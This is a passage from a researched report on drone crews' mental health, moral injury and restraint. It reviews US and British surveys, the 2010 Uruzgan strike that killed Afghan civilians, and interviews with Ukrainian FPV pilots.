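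How researchers score a checklist matters at least as much. The two 2014 papers appear to analyse the same survey, since they have almost the same number of respondents, the same response rate and the same 17 people with the highest scores. In one, Chappelle and colleagues reported the 4.3 percent who matched the symptom pattern. In the other, Chappelle and colleagues counted only those who scored at least 50 out of 85, which takes an average rating of about "moderate" across the items, and the rate was 1.6 percent. Neither figure is wrong, but a writer can make drone crews look traumatised or untroubled by choosing which one to cite.

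Medical records accumulate over years, whereas a checklist covers the past month, and the records include marital counselling as well as psychiatric illness. But they omit anyone who never sought help, which probably explains much of the gap between the surveys and the records, in which fewer than 1 percent of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis.

Otto and Webber also studied only pilots, and distress may be more common among other crew members. In Air Force records through 2019, drone pilots had less than half the rate of mental health and behavioural problems found among airmen in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. The rest of the crew, including sensor operators, had about the same overall rate as other airmen but a 32 percent higher rate of PTSD. In Campo's interviews, sensor operators also reported more negative reactions to their first kill than pilots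 did. He had expected the reverse, because pilots carry more responsibility.

Comparisons with conventional pilots are no more consistent. An earlier survey by Chappelle's team, also summarised in *Drone Personnel*, found that 5 percent of 670 drone operators had symptoms that put them at high risk of PTSD, against 1 percent of 751 people who flew conventional aircraft. A 2023 review likewise concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). Severe illness seems to affect a small minority of drone crews, and researchers disagree about whether that minority is larger than among conventional aircrews.

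Problems milder than PTSD are much more common. In the British survey, 70 percent of respondents said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, and 41 percent reported potentially hazardous drinking. None had probable PTSD, so counting only PTSD cases would have missed these problems.

### Bystanders and responsibility

In the 2019 survey, crew members were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD the more often they had seen enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, or had felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. It made no difference whether anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders. Working more than 50 hours a week and being aged 31 to 40 also raised the odds.

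Chappelle and four colleagues had reported something similar in 2018, after interviewing 74 crew members about their emotional reactions to killing. They compared people by age, experience, number of strikes, familiarity with the target, quality of the video and what the strike had hit. Only seeing civilian casualties and seeing unintended property damage raised the risk of reporting a negative reaction, each by a factor of 1.9.

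Campo's interviews support this. Compared with an operator's first strike, the odds of a negative emotional reaction were about three times as high when friendly troops were in danger and about seven times as high when a strike had caused, or nearly caused, unintended casualties. He had relatively few such strikes to compare, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Reactions to killing an intended target were more mixed. About a fifth of those who remembered an emotional response to their first strike had felt both good and bad about it. They were typically pleased to have helped soldiers on the ground and sorry to have taken a life.

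The most recent evidence, on moral injury, comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, an analysis of about 370 people that Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues presented in August 2026. They asked how often each person had encountered 16 kinds of combat event on screen and how much support came from peers and leaders, then related the answers to moral injury from witnessing wrongs, from the person's own conduct and from betrayal by others. Exposure to combat events was about twice as strongly connected with moral injury as support was. The events that mattered most involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility, and they were most clearly connected with moral injury from witnessing wrongs. Support from leaders made the most difference to feelings of betrayal.

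The questionnaire may account for some of this result. The team used the Moral Injury Events Scale, on which people report wrongs they have seen, committed or suffered. Someone who reports on another form that she watched non-combatants die is likely to report on this scale that she witnessed something wrong, whether or not it still troubles her. The scale therefore measures moral judgements about events more directly than lasting distress. Still, the result agrees with the PTSD survey and both sets of interviews, none of which used the scale.

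Together, these studies suggest that crews suffer most when harm comes to people they think they should have protected. This fits what British crews told Lee, as many saw their role as guarding soldiers and civilians. One pilot was watching over a patrol when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed a vehicle. The flash on his screen stayed with him, even though he had not fired at anyone.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that a detailed picture of the victim is what awakens conscience, because neither Campo nor Chappelle's team found that crews with sharper video or a longer acquaintance with the target reacted worse. Campo's interviewees all denied forming a personal connection with anyone they killed, even after long surveillance. He observed that Air Force crews can watch archived strike videos in high definition without any sign of widespread distress, and argued that what affected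 them was being responsible for a death.

But the British pilot who had watched a man play with his children clearly reacted to what he had seen. Several explanations could reconcile his reaction with the American results. Standard-definition video may already show enough for crews to see a victim as human, so extra sharpness adds little. An interview study with 74 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Or familiarity with a victim may cause sadness but not the kind of guilt that a crew member would report to a researcher, especially a fellow officer like Campo.

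### Hours, careers and the people who left

Crews mostly blame their stress on working conditions. When Chappelle's team asked them in 2012 for their main sources of stress, they named understaffing, long hours, rotating shifts and extra administrative duties, but not combat. British respondents also named the timing of the work and their shift patterns most often. Reporters who describe any exhausted drone pilot as haunted by killing therefore ignore what most of these pilots say.

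The two causes are hard to separate because poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating all count towards PTSD on the checklist and are also common among people who work nights. Of the American crew members who did not meet the PTSD criteria, 32 percent had at least moderate trouble sleeping. Shift work cannot explain everything, though, because about two-thirds of the 47 who met the criteria had repeated, disturbing memories of a stressful military experience. Those memories may not have come from drone work, since a quarter of the whole sample had previously been on combat deployments.

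Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to match the PTSD pattern, and those who had spent more than two years in the job were 2.6 times as likely. Tiredness could explain the link with long hours, but a longer week also means more time watching people die. Chappelle and colleagues found that hours and time in the job together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who had symptoms.

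Career worries probably push the reported rates down. An American pilot with a psychiatric diagnosis stops flying until treatment succeeds and the Air Force grants a waiver, which may take months. Crew members may also fear losing their security clearances. Respondents were promised anonymity, but commanders sent the survey invitation and many people would have answered at work. If so, pilots' unusually good records are partly due to the service selecting healthy people and partly due to those people not reporting symptoms.

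Claiming war trauma from a job in an air-conditioned room also carries some shame. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?*, Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2024) interviewed 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel who knew the crews' working environment, including scholars, a therapist and military personnel. The interviewees thought that drone pilots suffered because of their work, and that their distance from the battlefield made other people more likely to look down on them for suffering. Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, and they described differences between countries and units. Some public evidence of the attitude does exist. When the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", and the Pentagon soon withdrew it.

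Self-selection is harder to assess, because it could bias the results in either direction. Only about half of the crews answered the 2012 survey, and those in distress may have been more eager to be heard or more anxious to avoid the subject. People who had already left did not receive the questionnaire. Colon Rivera and colleagues raise the possibility that people who see the most morally injurious events are more likely to leave, in which case surveys of those who remain would understate the distress the job causes.

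Some trainees leave before they ever join a crew. Colonel Mark Hoehn, who oversaw training for Predator and Reaper crews, told Campo that he informed trainees they were going to kill and gave them a chance to opt out. Those who opt out show restraint about as clearly as anyone can, but surveys of serving crews don't include them.

### The "PlayStation mentality"

In 2010 Chris Cole, Mary Dobbing and Amy Hailwood published *Convenient Killing*, a report for a British pacifist group, the Fellowship of Reconciliation. They argued that distance from the target lowers the threshold for launching an attack, and that operators see "mere blips on a screen" instead of people. They called this the "PlayStation mentality", which became the best-known criticism of drone crews.

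Lee calls his answer the distance paradox. He argues that through most of the history of air power, airmen grew more distant from their victims, both physically and emotionally, until a wartime bomber crew could burn a city without seeing anyone in it. The Reaper reduced the emotional distance but not the physical distance. Its crew may be a continent away, but at full magnification the camera shows about as much as a First World War fighter pilot saw from 100 yards, and the crew can still see the target after the shot. Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, argue that the distance that matters is mental. Lee quotes their view that an operator's attachment to a target depends on the sensor's resolution and the time spent watching.

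The evidence that crews find the killing real is strong. Almost all of Lee's interviewees described a racing heart or a surge of adrenaline around a strike. In Campo's sample, 94 percent reported some emotional, social or intellectual response to their first strike, and all 111 rejected the comparison with video games. That unanimity is a little less impressive because of how Campo раised the subject. He asked how they stopped the work from becoming a video game, and his interview sheet listed "Stupid Question, Y / N?" as the follow-up. Crew members who wanted to keep a colleague's respect were unlikely to answer no. About one in six told him that distance left them feeling mentally disconnected, although some meant cut off from the troops they supported.

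Critics of drones could accept all of this and keep their main point. Cole and his co-authors made a claim about how readily operators attack, and a pounding heart does not refute it, since hunters' hearts pound too. Lee met one man who said he missed the "satisfaction and thrill" of planning a successful strike, and another whose pulse barely moved when he killed. Both seem to have been unusual, but neither thought he was playing a game. Successful strikes also earned respect among the American crews, who spent most of their time on monotonous surveillance. "Striking is street cred," one told Campo. That incentive to fire would be just as strong for someone who knew that the person on the screen was real.

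A close view can also be inaccurate, as one crew discovered after misreading hours of video over Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010. An operator can feel deeply involved with the people on the screen and still be mistaken about who they are.

### Shots they did not take

Campo came closest to measuring restraint itself. He asked some of his interviewees about missions on which they had nearly fired. Twenty-two of those he asked, more than a third, described delaying or refusing an attack because something "did not feel right", and all 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths or damage.

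A smaller number, eight of the 111, said they were uncomfortable with killing itself. Four of them had avoided a mission for that reason. Two told their commanders, and the other two quietly rearranged the flying schedule so that they would not be on shift when a strike was likely. The remaining four kept flying out of duty or because they did not want to let their squadron down. An Air Force psychologist told Campo that at least ten crew members had been taken off flying duties in four years because of an aversion to killing.

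These answers weaken the simplest version of the distance theory. Grossman had written that he could not find a single case of a combatant refusing to kill at maximum range, but Campo's interviews include several, from much farther away than any range Grossman had considered. The answers do not show that distance has no effect. Campo had no comparable interviews with infantrymen or bomber crews, so nobody can tell whether a third is high or low. Some of the stories may have improved in memory, and he did not check them against recordings. He also interviewed only people who had killed at least once, which excludes anyone who refused from the beginning.

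Someone else presumably flew the mission that the two operators avoided by altering the schedule, so their reluctance protected nobody on the ground. An operator who avoids a mission leaves the attack to people with fewer doubts, when telling the crew that a target looks wrong might stop it. The others, who stayed silent for their squadron's sake, felt the same awkwardness that kept Milgram's participants at the switches, and their commander did not have to be in the room for them to feel it.

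In Lee's interviews, two people described similar refusals, saying they had reached a point where they could no longer kill even a confirmed enemy fighter in an authorised strike. One sensor operator, whom Lee calls Jake, recalled having to choose which of two men to hit, because one missile could not reach both, and asking himself what right he had to decide. Yet his distress did not stop him from killing, at least for a time, and he said he hated that he now seemed able to live with having killed.

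Most of the strikes that British crews abandoned had less to do with conscience. A pilot who fires once in five or six attempts may have stopped the other times because civilians appeared, permission did not arrive or the rules forbade the shot. Obeying such a rule still takes some restraint, and it can be unpleasant. One pilot told Lee that abandoned strikes caused the most trouble, because he had to leave a dangerous enemy alive and his body had no release from the adrenaline. If other crews feel the same, the build-up to a strike gives them a physical urge to finish it.

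The health surveys can't distinguish people who stopped an attack from those who ignored a doubt and fired, because both may end up distressed. A crew member may also be distressed because she watched the enemy murder a villager, which had nothing to do with her own willingness to kill. Distress among drone crews is good evidence that many of them care what happens on the screen, but it is almost useless for measuring how often that concern changes what they do. It is even less useful for judging other operators, such as Ukraine's FPV pilots, who work near the front and may be in danger themselves.

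In its defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to conduct a larger study of PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). Task & Purpose reported that the study should also cover support staff, disrupted sleep and the effects of witnessing deaths remotely. A proposed text published by the House Rules Committee gave the Pentagon 12 months from the act's passage, which would make the report due in December 2026. No results appear to have been published by the start of that month. These accounts do not list how often operators refuse or call off an attack among the study's topics.

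## The Uruzgan strike of 2010: hours of video and a wrong conclusion

On the morning of 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles in southern Afghanistan, near the border between Uruzgan and Daikundi provinces. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours and mistaken the passengers, all civilians, for Taliban fighters. Researchers survey drone crews after strikes, but the US Army's file on this one includes a transcript of what the crew said in the hours before it.

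*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the transcript to study how the crew and the troops on the ground built a case for attacking. The geographer Derek Gregory drew on the whole file of more than 2,000 pages in a series of essays that begins with Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran and parents taking children to see relatives. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

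### Who was watching

Before dawn, helicopters had taken a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. An AC-130 gunship then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. At 4:55 the team's air controller, who directed aircraft for the ground commander, said that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The Predator crew had not yet seen the vehicles when he said this. The gunship's crew could not confirm any weapons, so he sent the Predator crew to look for some.

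The Predator's pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Image analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video, and staff at a Special Forces command post in Kandahar watched it on a giant screen. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that the American surveillance, including the gunship's, lasted more than four hours.

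The ground commander, who had to decide whether to attack, could not see the vehicles. The analysts typed their observations into a chat room, the coordinator read them to the crew, and the pilot radioed the air controller, who told the commander. The analysts had no direct line to the controller and did not know which of their messages the pilot passed on.

At 8:46 the helicopters, both small Kiowas, attacked with missiles and rockets. The Predator did not fire. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Holder writes that the military's investigators identified only 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. The Army made 23 condolence payments for deaths, which suggests it came to accept the elders' count.

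### The reports of children

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* sets the analysts' chat messages beside the crew's conversation and the radio traffic, so readers can follow the reports of children from one group to the next.

| Time | Analysts in Florida, by chat | Crew in Nevada, among themselves | Air controller at Khod, by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:37 | At least one child near an SUV, helping men to load it | Disbelief, then "maybe a teenager" | Nothing yet |
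| 5:38 | Two children at the SUV | The coordinator has not seen two children | Two "possible children" and a possible rifle |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Two men seem to be wrestling in the pick-up | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 7:38–7:40 | Two children, later revised to one adolescent | About 12 years old | Two "possible children", then "early teens", then one adolescent |

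The pilot complained at 5:37 that the analysts should have said "possible child", and a minute later he added "possible" himself. He told investigators that he did this whenever the crew were unsure of a report. Holder argues that the crew had no authority to alter the analysts' reports. An intelligence sergeant maintained that the analysts had reported only possible children, but the messages he read into the record did not contain the word "possible".

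According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the Army concluded that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcript supports a narrower criticism, because the pilot mentioned children twice. Each time he made their presence sound less certain, and the second time the crew also made them sound older. The air controller promised to tell the commander and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous", although nobody had reported a child with a weapon.

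A more accurate message might not have saved the passengers. The commander later said that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12, so he may not have seen a child's presence as a reason to stop. But Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the Kandahar command post, concluded from the same report that any child must be quite young to be recognisable in such poor video.

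Another of the analysts' messages never reached Khod at all. Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from the village. The lead analyst wrote at 7:10 that they seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The coordinator replied that they might be flanking, and the pilot did not pass on her assessment. By the time of the strike, according to one investigator, the vehicles were about 15 kilometres from Khod, compared with 5.5 when the Americans first saw them. (Holder puts the final distance at 21.)

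### What the video could not show

The picture itself caused some of the confusion. For much of the watch, the crew viewed the scene from an aircraft at about 14,000 feet through an infra-red camera, which shows heat but not colour. The camera covered a narrow area, and nobody could hear the passengers speak. A woman who survived said that men and women had both got out to pray at about 6:17, but more than an hour later the analysts were still reporting no women. The video also could not show that the passengers were Hazaras, or that they had grouped together because they feared the Taliban.

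The crew's expectations added to the confusion. When they saw cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot said that such people wrapped their weapons in their clothes. The sensor operator thought a warm spot in the truck was "all their guns" and the dawn prayer was typical of the Taliban. Later, when the men got out without rifles, the crew decided the men had probably left them in the vehicles. The air controller asked whether the crew could see anything as large as a mortar. They could not, but began to discuss where the passengers might be hiding one.

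A sharper picture cannot clear a man of being a fighter if viewers assume he is hiding a rifle whenever they can't see one. But it might have shown that some of the passengers were women. Some officers in Kabul who watched the recording afterwards reportedly had little doubt that women were present, but they probably already knew who had died. Image quality also matters when no prejudice about Afghans is involved. In April 2011, a Predator crew helping Marines under fire killed American troops, who had looked like "fuzzy blobs" on the pilot's small screen, according to the Press Herald.

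The analysts made mistakes too. They agreed that some passengers had weapons, though none did, and the lead analyst found the prayer suspicious because her training had taught her that fighters prayed before attacking. But they kept reporting evidence that didn't fit this view. One of the Army's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a good target, and 13 where they changed the analysts' assessments to match. The crew's commander replied that the crew had grumbled only among themselves, and that the air controller was already leaning "extremely far forward" when they arrived. In Geographical Imaginations, Gregory sees merit in both positions. The controller suspected the vehicles first, without any video from the Predator, which weakens the case for blaming the strike on screens alone.

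Holder blames how the crew and the troops used the rules. To attack in self-defence, they had to show "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force, though under the American definition "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate. In practice they looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movements they could describe as tactical. They worked through these requirements without asking who else the passengers might be. Unlike the British rule of zero civilian casualties, these rules specified what the crew needed to find before someone could approve an attack. Holder does not claim that they knowingly targeted children.

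### When the helicopters stopped firing

The helicopter crews could not see the Predator's video. The ground commander had requested aircraft as a precaution, but the request became an emergency call as it passed between headquarters, and the crews took off believing the Special Forces team was in a fight. They had worked with the team before. One pilot thought its members were "about to get rolled". The flight's lieutenant spoke of trucks with heavy weapons, which the Predator crew had never identified.

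According to the Army's report, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times, the Kiowa stopped firing when its crew saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. Holder reports that the helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, and that women were first mentioned within six minutes of the strike and children identified within 25. Neither account gives the time when the firing stopped, but together they suggest that the crews stopped firing only after they had hit every vehicle.

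The helicopter crews were flying low in daylight and could see colours that the infra-red camera had missed during the night. This seems to support the idea that a better view encourages restraint, although the crews were also flying low before they fired the first missile. By the time they stopped, the survivors were outside the vehicles and trying to surrender, so the crews also had more to see. Their decision to stop does suggest that they had attacked because they were wrong about the passengers, not because they were willing to kill civilians.

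### Safety and time

The Predator crew were thousands of miles from danger, but their own safety did little to encourage restraint because they were worried about the soldiers at Khod. Defenders of remote weapons expect operators who are safe and unhurried to hold back, and a senior officer at the crew's base had boasted three months earlier, "We own time." The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call", since it protected those soldiers, though one investigator, a former brigade commander, had assumed that the conservative choice was not to fire.

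Time did not help much either, because the crew spent it looking for evidence of a threat. They also looked forward to the attack, and the sensor operator called the vehicles a "sweet" target. The Army praised the ground commander for waiting several hours, but concluded that the crew and the command posts had wasted that time. Restraint was not his only reason for waiting, since he had planned to let the vehicles come closer so that aircraft could destroy them all together. The commander, who had the authority to decide, was not safe himself, and by the time he approved the strike he believed that the Taliban were surrounding his team.

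The prediction fits what happened at Kandahar better. Cowan arrived shortly after 8:00, asked how far the vehicles were from the troops and advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike. He thought a show of force would achieve as much. His commander agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them. Nobody told the ground commander this. He insisted he had warned Kandahar that he was about to attack, but an officer there said they would have stopped him if he had. The surviving log of his reports ends two hours before the strike, so the investigators could not establish who was right.

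Colonel Gus Benton, in charge of Special Forces at Bagram, was as safe as Cowan, but at 8:20 he telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He thought the vehicles were approaching Khod, even though an icon on the video showed their direction. He had not looked at a map. Cowan may have done better because his job was to ask whether the evidence justified an attack, and he checked the distance before answering. If so, safety and time help when someone is assigned to question the target and can quickly reach the person who will decide.

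A later US military inquiry into an allegation of civilian casualties in Somalia, published by The Intercept as *Attachment 3-2*, supports the point about time. The reviewers contrasted methodical study of the video with an earlier assessment made under perceived pressure to finish quickly. They recommended telling analysts that accuracy mattered more than speed, and said that all operations staff could speak up at any point. At Uruzgan, the analysts spoke up repeatedly but the crew overruled them, so speaking up was not the main difficulty there.

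### How often crews call off a strike

One disaster cannot show how often drone crews make such mistakes, and Holder acknowledges that no comparable record exists to check whether this crew's behaviour was typical. Inquiries such as the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), which examined a strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, only provide more examples of failure. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of every time a crew considered attacking, including the times it did not fire.

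No such count appears to be public. Elliott (2011), in *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan*, noted that the US military did not even track the total number of civilians killed by its drone strikes and generally classified its reports on individual strikes. Only scattered cases are available, including the refusals that crews described to Campo and Lee.

Crews of conventional aircraft hold back too. Long War Journal's *US troops weather rockets, recoilless rifles, and grenades in Sabari* (2011) describes Kiowa pilots who saw a car speeding away from an attack on an American base. The car matched the description of one from an earlier attack, but the pilots could not identify anyone in it as a shooter, so they followed it and held their fire. At Kunduz in September 2009, the pilots of two F-15s saw crowds around a pair of hijacked fuel tankers and proposed flying low to scatter them.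 A German commander on the ground overruled them, and the strike that followed killed at least 60 civilians.

The closest thing to a comparison of failure rates favours manned aircraft over drones. Larry Lewis, an adviser to the US military, analysed air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. When casualties did occur, their number was similar for both, according to a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*.

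This is a serious objection to the claim that patient surveillance makes drones safer for civilians, but it does not isolate the effect of a remote crew. Drones and jets may have attacked different kinds of target, and the data are classified. The comparison also covers only attacks that took place, so it cannot show which crews more often decided not to attack. A strike like Uruzgan would presumably count as a failure of manned aircraft because helicopters killed the victims, even though a drone crew had tracked them.

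In the year after General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, tightened limits on air attacks in July 2009, civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by more than a third. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, which draws on interviews with drone pilots, military lawyers and air controllers, reports that civilian casualties rose sharply after the Trump administration loosened the rules. Other things about the war also changed, but both episodes suggest that what commanders permit can greatly affect civilian casualties even when the cameras stay much the same.

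### Who faced discipline

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, found that the attack followed the rules of engagement but violated the intent of McChrystal's order to limit civilian casualties. He blamed the Predator crew's inaccurate reporting and the poor work of the command posts, which took 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade commanders, and gave two junior officers a milder written admonishment. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times.

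McHale had no power to recommend discipline for the Predator crew, who belonged to the Air Force. He wrote that a "Top Gun" mentality at their base had distorted their reports. The Air Force held its own inquiry, which accepted that the crew's faulty communications had "clouded the picture" but rejected the charge that they had been too eager to use force. The Air Force released only five of the inquiry's 38 pages.

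Some of the blame shifted to the lead image analyst, a civilian contractor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), an Army captain ordered the attack based partly on her analysis, and an Air Force lawyer later claimed that it was the main basis for the captain's decision. She had reported that the vehicles were leaving the area, but the captain never received that message.

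## Drone pilots in Ukraine: headsets, kill videos and points

Findings about Predator and Reaper crews may not hold for drone pilots in Ukraine. Both see their targets through a camera, but their work differs in many other ways. The Predator crew over Uruzgan watched three vehicles for hours and never fired, while a pilot in Ukraine may kill three or four people in a day, working from a basement or dugout that the enemy is trying to find.

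### How an FPV attack works

A basic team has a pilot, a spotter and a technician, according to Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026). A surveillance drone, often a small commercial quadcopter, finds a target and sends back video. The technician prepares the FPV drone and its explosive charge, and the pilot puts on goggles and flies it into the target, which may be 25 kilometres away. The charge explodes and the pilot's picture disappears. *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) quotes a veteran who preferred an ordinary screen, because in goggles he could not watch the surveillance video or see a colleague pointing out where to fly.

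The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes footage of a drone attack on a Russian soldier by Ukraine's Spartan Brigade in April 2026. The soldier noticed the drone only when it had nearly reached him. Its camera showed him panic, throw up his hands and start to run before the video cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed his body and zoomed in on his face. The newspaper could not verify the footage.

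Unlike a Reaper pilot, who may know a man's daily routine before killing him, an FPV pilot often knows nothing about the person being attacked. But the FPV pilot may see a frightened face from a few metres away just before impact, when there is hardly any time to turn aside. The explosion destroys the camera, so only another drone can show the pilot what happened. Some Ukrainian pilots instead fly drones that drop explosives and return, so they can keep watching the victim, as a Reaper crew does.

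Ukrainian pilots also attack far more often than Reaper crews, who spend most of their time watching. One brigade, Birds of Magyar, flew more than 11,600 sorties in March 2025 and hit over 5,300 targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). A pilot with the callsign Kiper told Kyiv Post that he had flown several thousand sorties since 2023 and that his drones had hit more than 500 Russian soldiers. If killing wears down hesitation, as the woodlouse experiment suggested, these pilots have many more opportunities to lose their hesitation than Reaper crews do.

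Drone pilots in Ukraine are in danger themselves. Veterans told Skorokhod and colleagues that people generally consider their job safer than the infantry's, but that Russian forces treat drone crews as priority targets because they do reconnaissance for other units. The danger grows when a crew changes position or goes looking for a lost drone, so crews now stay at their positions for longer. One man spent only 21 days away from his in nine months. Unlike American and British drone crews, he did not drive home to his family after each shift, but he also could not reconsider an attack as safely as they can. The argument that remote operators are free to wait applies only partly to a pilot whom the enemy is hunting and whose drone is running out of battery.

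On some FPV drones, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software then tracks it and steers the final approach, even if jamming cuts the link. Because the pilot still chooses the target, the drone is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. But nobody can call off the attack if the link fails, so the pilot's last chance to refuse may come earlier, while the target is still too small on the screen to make out a face or raised hands.

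Ukraine is also training AI models on its database of verified battlefield activity, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Crews submit videos to prove hits, so few of the videos are likely to show a pilot looking again and calling off a strike. A model trained mainly on them would have few examples from which to learn when to hold fire.

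### What former operators said about killing through a screen

The most detailed account of these pilots' experience comes from Veteran Hub, a Ukrainian charity that supports former soldiers and their families. Between March and June 2026, its researchers studied 39 drone operators who had left the military within the previous two years. Thirty-two had flown strike missions, and the other seven had done only non-strike work, such as reconnaissance. Most had already seen combat in another role, and all had volunteered for the military. The researchers recruited them through social media, partner organisations and the charity's contacts, then interviewed them in Kyiv or by video call.

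Interviews by Skorokhod and colleagues did not support their expectation that working through a screen might make combat seem less real. When asked directly whether a strike resembled a computer game, veterans said they had noticed no similarity, although some thought the images looked alike. Experience with games also seemed to matter little to the work. A 39-year-old recalled stepping outside after a flight and seeing on the horizon a power line that his drone had just passed. This kind of sight reminds a pilot that the place on the screen is nearby, but a pilot in Nevada is too far away to see it.

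Several veterans also heard the battle over a radio channel that drone crews shared with the infantry. One said that screams and news of deaths kept crews "grounded" even when they were warm and fairly comfortable in a basement. This makes it hard to tell how much the camera made the war seem real. The suffering the pilots heard was also their own side's, which could make them more eager to strike rather than less.

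A few veterans did describe feeling distant from the killing. One, a former infantryman, remembered shaking when he killed with small arms and said that killing with a drone did not feel the same. He added that some people enjoyed "this game", though he hadn't liked it much himself. His comparison is useful because he had killed in both ways, whereas Campo interviewed only drone crews. It supports the old expectation that distance makes killing easier, but it is one man's memory, and he may have been more frightened when the enemy could shoot back.

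Others coped by treating the work as unreal. A 38-year-old said he would have lost his mind if he had taken it personally, so he recorded each strike as "just another tick in a report". Another tried out different weapons and went after Russians in harder places, building up his skill and reputation. Skorokhod and colleagues call this detachment a psychological defence. The men clearly knew they were killing people. This suggests that an operator can find the killing real and still think about it in a way that makes the next attack easier, which fits Bandura's concept of moral disengagement.

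Pilots' feelings about strikes often faded. One man at first felt anger when he killed, and later excitement, refusing to drink his morning coffee until he had killed someone. Eventually he felt apathy, and killing became "just... work". Others said they had stopped seeing Russians as people like themselves, or that killing had become boring. But one veteran found every strike difficult, because whenever he struck a Russian he thought of Ukrainian soldiers and how the same could happen to them.

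The researchers found no grounds to conclude that striking the enemy had by itself substantially harmed the veterans' mental health. Some missed getting results when they could not strike. They were more troubled by guiding an assault group and being unable to help when it came under fire, or by flying low over bodies to identify a dead friend. American crews likewise reported more distress when people they wanted to protect were harmed.

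The study is weaker evidence on trauma than on the sense of reality. To protect interviewees, the researchers avoided detailed questions about losses and potentially traumatic experiences. They used a quality-of-life questionnaire, not a test for PTSD, and seven people are too few to serve as a comparison group for 32. They also excluded veterans whose combat injuries prevented them from living independently. The researchers warn that their findings do not generalise to all operators, and they think some may suffer moral injury after they leave.

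The interviews also contain direct evidence of restraint. In one case, Russian soldiers occupied a building while civilians sheltered in its basement. A drone crew could have dropped explosives there but did not. Veterans attributed such decisions to orders not to strike when civilians were in the target area and to their own wish not to harm them. They also said the unit or brigade usually made the decision, not the pilot alone.

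In other cases, crews carried out the strike despite civilians in the area. One participant explained that the brigade's mission was to protect its infantry, and some argued that civilians who refused to evacuate had accepted the risk. Under the law of war, however, civilians who stay in a combat zone keep their protection. The study doesn't report how many attacks crews abandoned or carried out in these conditions, so it cannot show which was more common.

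### The pilots who sleep well

In May 2026, Kyiv Post interviewed nine leading pilots at a flying competition the Ukrainian armed forces had organised in the western town of Truskavets. It asked them more bluntly how they felt about the Russian soldiers they had watched themselves maim or kill, and how they slept. All nine said they slept fine. Several said that any Russian soldier who entered Ukraine had made himself a legitimate target. Kiper, the man with more than 500 hits, admitted to "some pleasure".

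No commanders or press officers sat in on the interviews, and the newspaper withheld the pilots' names, so they had some freedom to speak. But they were successful pilots at a contest, where those who had broken down or asked for other work were unlikely to be. Most of those interviewed were still serving in combat units, which gave them more reason to say they were fine than pilots who had gone home.

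Their answers do not really contradict the Veteran Hub study. Its participants linked their sleep problems to broken shifts and night work, and Skorokhod and colleagues list disturbed sleep among the obstacles veterans face in civilian life. Neither group named killing enemy soldiers as its main burden, which fits Bandura's observation about killings that pilots think are justified.

Sound sleep also does not show that a pilot lacks restraint. One of the nine, Artem, said he did not like killing and that he thought of each attack as preventing one on his comrades. He also had no pity for the enemy and called a hit "just a statistic". His account does not establish whether he would spare a soldier who raised his hands.

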